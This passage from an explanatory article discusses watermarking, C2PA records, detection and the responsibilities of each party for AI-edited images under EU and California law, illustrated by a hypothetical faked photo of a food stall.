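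If compression and further editing damage a marked picture so that each bit has only a 75% chance of being right, the picture will match 48 bits on average, and the detector will recognise only about a third of such pictures. Lowering the requirement to 44 matches would catch about 90% of them, but it would also flag one unmarked picture in 540. On a platform that checks 100 million unmarked pictures a day, daily false alarms would rise from about 350 to about 185,000.

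A watermark usually doesn't show which part of a picture a model changed. Pasting the original pixels back after an edit also limits the editor's watermark to the masked strip, which was 2.4% of the poster in the earlier example. Editing software therefore needs to add its watermark after this step.

### Detection without a mark

Forensic detectors look for unintended traces that image models leave. According to Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, they are not yet reliable enough under the European Union's code of practice on marking AI content.

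When fakes are rare, most of the warnings from even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong. Suppose a newspaper receives 1,000 photographs from readers, 20 of them altered by AI. A detector that catches 90% of the altered ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 18 altered and 49 genuine photographs, so only about 27% of its warnings will be right. If the detector flags the picture of the rats, the stallholder has a reason to investigate, but the flag doesn't prove that the picture was altered.

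A hosted provider can also store a fingerprint, a compact description of a picture, for every output and later compare a suspicious picture with its records. This doesn't require a mark in the file, but it works only for pictures that passed through the provider's computers.

### What survives further editing

| Method | What it records | After a screenshot | After an edit in other software |
|---|---|---|---|
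| C2PA manifest | Actions, tools, earlier files and signer | Lost | Lost or invalid, unless the software supports C2PA |
| Watermark | Usually an identifier | Usually readable | Weaker, sometimes unreadable |
| Provider's fingerprints | A description of each output | Usually still matches | Matches if the picture is similar enough |
| Forensic detector | Nothing | Less reliable | Less reliable |

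Watermarks generally survive ordinary compression and resizing much better than deliberate attempts to remove them. In a watermark-removal competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, the winning team reported in 2025 that it had removed the marks from 95.7% of the test images with little visible damage. These were experts trying hard, so the figure doesn't measure how many marks disappear in everyday use.

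Platforms often fail to keep or display signed records. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description.

It is hard to say which watermark is most durable. Garina notes that there are no widely accepted benchmarks yet, so companies will at first rely on their own tests. A company can choose which kinds of damage to test and how many false alarms to tolerate, and both choices can greatly change the result.

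Combining methods makes sense because they fail in different ways. Under the EU code, companies should generally use at least two. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) lists signed and time-stamped metadata, where the file format allows it, plus an invisible watermark. Texts of fewer than 200 tokens need no watermark.

### When marking is optional software

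Whether a downloaded model's outputs are watermarked depends on the program that runs the weights. The code released with the first Stable Diffusion added a watermark in a separate step, after the model had generated the image. Other programs could run the same weights without that step, and many of their users would never have known it existed.

Developers can also build the watermark into the weights, for example by training the decoder to produce pictures that already contain the pattern. Researchers at Meta and the French institute Inria demonstrated this in 2023. This method prevents people from leaving out the mark by accident, but anyone with the weights can still change them, and even harmless fine-tuning may weaken the pattern.

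Public detectors let the stallholder check a picture, but they also let a forger check whether a mark is still there.

A watermark is therefore a useful default for open-weight models, but the developer can't enforce it. It will label pictures made by people who are honest or never change the settings, and these probably include a large share of the misleading pictures that people pass on without bad intentions. But if the picture of the rats has no mark, that isn't evidence that it is genuine.

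### One edited photograph and five parties

Suppose a company published the open-weight editor behind the picture. A hobbyist then trained a LoRA add-on that makes the editor's results look like ordinary phone snapshots, and a model-sharing site offered it for download. A small firm combined the model and the add-on in a phone app that adds no marks. A rival stallholder then uploaded a photograph of the satay stall and asked the app to add rats.

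| Party | What it knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Some people would use the editor to fake photographs | Build in a watermark, publish marking code, test for misuse before release |
| Fine-tuner | The add-on makes pictures look more authentic | Add marking instructions, or decide not to publish |
| Model-sharing site | The add-on's description, and any complaints | Ask for marking code, remove the add-on after complaints |
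| App maker | The app's pictures carry no mark | Mark every picture, offer a way to report abuse |
| User | The stall had no rats | Not make or post the picture |

Most of the blame belongs to the user, because only the user knew that this particular picture was false. Among the others, the app maker had the best opportunity to help. It knew its pictures were unmarked and could have started marking them for all its users with one update. If it ran the model on its own computers, it could also have kept records that linked the picture to an account.

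The base developer could have made misuse less likely in every product built on its model, but couldn't have ruled it out. The fine-tuner's share of responsibility depends on what the add-on is for. An add-on that produces a snapshot style has many legitimate uses, such as advertising mock-ups. Someone who trains an add-on to imitate a particular person without that person's permission knows much more about the likely harm.

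If the rival had run the model on a home computer, no app maker would have been involved. The base developer, the fine-tuner and the site would have had the same limited influence as before, and no company could have marked or refused this request.

### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides the duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for purely personal purposes. Providers must mark generated or manipulated images, video, audio and text in a machine-readable format and make sure that people can detect that the content was generated or manipulated. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, which include realistic false pictures of existing objects and places as well as people.

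Providers don't have to mark outputs when the system only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter its input. Brightening the photograph of the stall would probably be exempt, while adding rats would not. Otherwise, the law requires a mark showing that AI produced or changed the picture, but according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), providers don't have to keep the full edit history that C2PA makes possible.

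These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. For systems already on the market by then, amendments adopted in July extended the deadline to 2 December 2026, according to the copy of the official text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Systems released later, such as FLUX 3 Image Klein in October, get no extra time. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

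The code of practice is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to comply. The European Commission's *Strong backing for code of practice on transparency of AI-generated content* lists Black Forest Labs, Meta and Mistral among the companies committed to the code's section for providers. All three have published model weights, so at least some open-weight developers accept marking duties for their own products.

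In the example, the app maker is a provider even if it trained nothing. Paul Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* explains that Article 50 covers AI systems rather than models, so it applies to companies that build on someone else's model. The app maker may rely on the base developer's watermark, but it remains responsible for showing that the system complies.

The rival stallholder is a deployer, because the picture served a business purpose. According to the European Commission, it is enough for a deployer to decide what to use the system for and how, even without technical control over it. A person who sets out to deceive visitors is unlikely to add an honest label, but authorities can then act against the missing label as well as the deception.

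A private visitor who made the same picture as a prank would have no duty to label it under Article 50. The guidelines' list of uses outside its scope includes deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and spread on social media. Garina's account of the earlier draft suggested that an individual might have to disclose a public deepfake on a matter of public interest, so the final version seems clearer and more lenient on this point. The app maker would still have to mark the picture, and other laws, such as defamation law, would still apply.

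Services that only pass on other people's pictures are not deployers either. The Commission encourages them to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 doesn't require it. This is a weak point in the system, because people can't use a manifest they never receive. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice may interpret the law differently.

### The open-source exemption

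The AI Act exempts free and open-source AI systems from many of its rules, but not from Article 50 or its list of banned practices. A free app that generates pictures therefore has to mark them as AI-generated, even if all its code is public.

*What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* explains that a model becomes a system only when someone adds components such as a user interface. Article 50 doesn't apply to open-source models and components on their own, although the Commission encourages their developers to build in marking where feasible. A developer that publishes weights and also runs a hosted editor may therefore have to mark pictures made with the editor, but not those that other people make with the downloaded weights.

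Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Their providers must document the model for authorities and for companies that build on it, but open-source developers are exempt unless the model poses what the law calls systemic risk. They must still respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. According to inno3's *Open source and AI*, these duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose sanctions until August 2026.

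Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a model with published weights qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets people use, change and share it. Licences limited to research or non-commercial use don't qualify, so many models that journalists call open source fall outside the exemption.

### When changing a model makes someone its provider

Under the same 2025 guidelines, as a rule of thumb, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for ordinary models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification, including any new training data.

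ACEdit shows how far ordinary fine-tuning is from this threshold. Dorfman and colleagues trained the add-on, a LoRA, in about 4.4 hours on a single NVIDIA B200 chip. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, this chip performs at most about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The total is therefore no more than

4.4 × 3,600 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

A third of 10²³ is about 3.3 × 10²², over 900 times as much. The chip would have to run at full speed for nearly six months to perform that much computation. The 2026 amendments don't change this, since they revise many parts of the Act but not the definition of a general-purpose model or the duties of its providers.

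The threshold makes sense for paperwork, because a hobbyist who spent an afternoon training a LoRA shouldn't have to answer for the copyright policy behind an entire model. But computing power is a poor measure of harm, since an add-on that imitates a real person without permission can take as little training as one that makes festival posters.

Someone who stays far below the threshold can still become the provider of a *system*, because no minimum amount of computing power applies here. The 2026 guidelines give the example of a company that modifies an existing generative system with new training data and puts it into service under its own name. An organiser who fine-tunes an editor and offers it to other festivals as a poster tool would have to mark the pictures it produces. She might have the same duty if only her own staff used it, because the guidelines also count in-house systems.

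The hobbyist who uploads only the add-on probably has neither role, because the training was too small to create a new model in the legal sense and a file of weights isn't a system. This is the right result for most harmless add-ons, but it also means Article 50 gives authorities little to use against someone who publishes an add-on made for deception.

### The new ban on sexual images made without consent

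The 2026 amendments added a ban that depends on what a system does rather than how much training it took. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may place on the EU market a system intended to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

The ban also covers systems made for other purposes if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification" and the provider has no adequate safeguards. For open-weight editors, the ban's reach depends largely on what counts as "significant". Writing a new training program presumably would, but a court could reasonably decide that loading a ready-made add-on doesn't, since it takes only a few clicks. In that case, base developers would have to account for add-ons when designing their safeguards.

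The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, filters and abuse detection among the possible safeguards. Cleaning the data is the most relevant to open weights because it happens before release. When users get around a safeguard, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the system, considering circumstances that include open-source release. Lawmakers thus accepted that a developer can't repair copies it no longer controls, but they didn't exempt it from acting before release.

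Deployers may not use any system to make such images. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes purely personal use, so someone who makes them privately will probably have to answer under criminal law instead, which the Act leaves in force.

### California's rules for providers, licensees and hosting sites

California's AI Transparency Act applies to generative AI services that are publicly accessible in the state and have more than one million monthly visitors or users. Its main duties took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's. According to National Law Review, lawmakers moved the date from 1 January to match the EU's timetable.

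Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) reports that these providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label and provide a free public detection tool. The rules do not cover text. The hidden disclosure identifies the provider, the system and the time of creation or alteration. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* requires it to be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. The feasibility condition matters a great deal, given how well experts removed watermarks in the 2024 competition.

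A provider that licenses its system must require licensees by contract to keep the disclosure working. If the provider learns that a licensee has disabled the disclosure, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* gives the penalty as $5,000 per violation.

This suits a provider with a few hundred business customers, but it doesn't fit open weights well. A developer often doesn't know who has downloaded its model, so it may never learn about the change. Revoking a licence removes the right to use the file, but the file stays on the user's computer. Some developers can't revoke their licence at all. The Apache 2.0 licence, which Black Forest Labs chose for the smallest FLUX.2 klein, grants copyright permission irrevocably and doesn't require anyone to mark pictures. A developer with more than a million users would find it hard to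 reconcile such a licence with California's rules.

California's 2025 amendment therefore adds duties for sites that let Californians download the source code or weights of generative systems. From 1 January 2027, these sites must not knowingly offer a system that doesn't place the required disclosures in its outputs, whether or not users pay (Mayer Brown, 2025). Large online platforms will also have to show users the provenance data they find and may not knowingly remove it. Duties for makers of cameras and phones begin in 2028.

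The rule for hosting sites could affect open-weight models more than the licence rule, because a few sites distribute most of these models. A site could require working marking code before accepting an upload. But the word "knowingly" suggests that sites don't have to test every model in advance, and it's unclear how the rule applies to a LoRA add-on, which can't generate anything by itself. A site also can't stop someone from running the downloaded weights with different code.

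| Party | EU marking and labelling rules | California's AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that publishes only weights | No marking duty under Article 50 | Hard to apply, since downloads don't reveal the number of users |
| Fine-tuner who publishes only an add-on | Probably none | Probably none |
| Model-sharing site | No marking duty for the models it hosts | From 2027, may not knowingly offer systems without disclosures |
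| App maker | Must mark pictures | Must mark pictures if the app has over a million monthly users |
| Business user | Must disclose deepfakes | No general duty to label |
| Private user | No duty to label | No general duty to label |

The small app in the example would have to mark its pictures in the EU but probably not in California. The satay stallholder couldn't sue under the Californian law in any case because, as Morgan Lewis points out, only state authorities can enforce it.

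### What licences forbid

A developer can also set conditions in the licence. The first Stable Diffusion licence prohibited using the model to break the law, exploit minors, defame or harass people, or spread verifiably false information to harm others. People who shared a modified version had to pass these restrictions on. The rival stallholder's picture would have violated them.

That licence reserved the developer's right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", although Stability AI had no technical way to do this on a computer running the model offline.

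Other licences restrict much less. Apache 2.0 doesn't limit what people use a model for. Meta's Llama licences forbid certain uses and require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

Little public evidence suggests that developers enforce such bans against individual users. When Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model, Meta called the use unauthorised but had few ways to stop it. To enforce a ban, a developer has to discover the violation, identify the user and decide that a lawsuit, possibly in another country, is worth the cost. The person harmed usually isn't a party to the licence, so they can't enforce it.

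Licences influence businesses that have something to lose. In June 2024, the model-sharing site Civitai temporarily banned models based on Stable Diffusion 3 because it found the licence unclear, and Stability AI rewrote the licence the following month. However, the dispute was over commercial rights and fees, not harm to third parties. So a licence is more likely to change what a company offers than what an anonymous user makes at home.

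### Whether accountability disappears or moves

Critics of open weights often argue that nobody is accountable once a model is public. Others argue that accountability moves to the people who build and use products based on it.

EU law mostly follows the second view. In the example, the app maker has to mark pictures even though it didn't train the base model, and the rival stallholder has to label the picture despite having no technical control over the app. Both run businesses, so an authority has a good chance of finding them. Someone is therefore still responsible even though the model's weights are open.

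The result changes if a private visitor makes the picture at home and posts it from an anonymous account. There is no app maker, and Article 50 doesn't require a label. The visitor may still be liable for defamation, but a claim is little use unless the stallholder can find out who the visitor was. A hosted editor might have had a record of the request and the account behind it, but the developer of a downloaded model has no such record.

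Moving responsibility can also leave it with people less able to prevent harm. A small app maker can add a watermark but may not have the money or skill to test whether the underlying model resists misuse. Supervision also becomes more scattered. Under the 2026 amendments, the EU's AI Office generally supervises systems whose provider also made the general-purpose model, and systems built into very large platforms. An app based on another company's weights usually falls to national authorities, which may have to supervise many small firms instead of one large one.

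Hosting doesn't guarantee accountability either, as the slow response to Grok showed. It is too early to tell how often authorities will pursue app makers under the new rules, and the EU's last marking deadline passed only on 2 December 2026. For now, the satay stallholder's best lead is probably the account that first posted the picture, because the chat service may be able to identify the account's owner even when the picture has no trace of the model.
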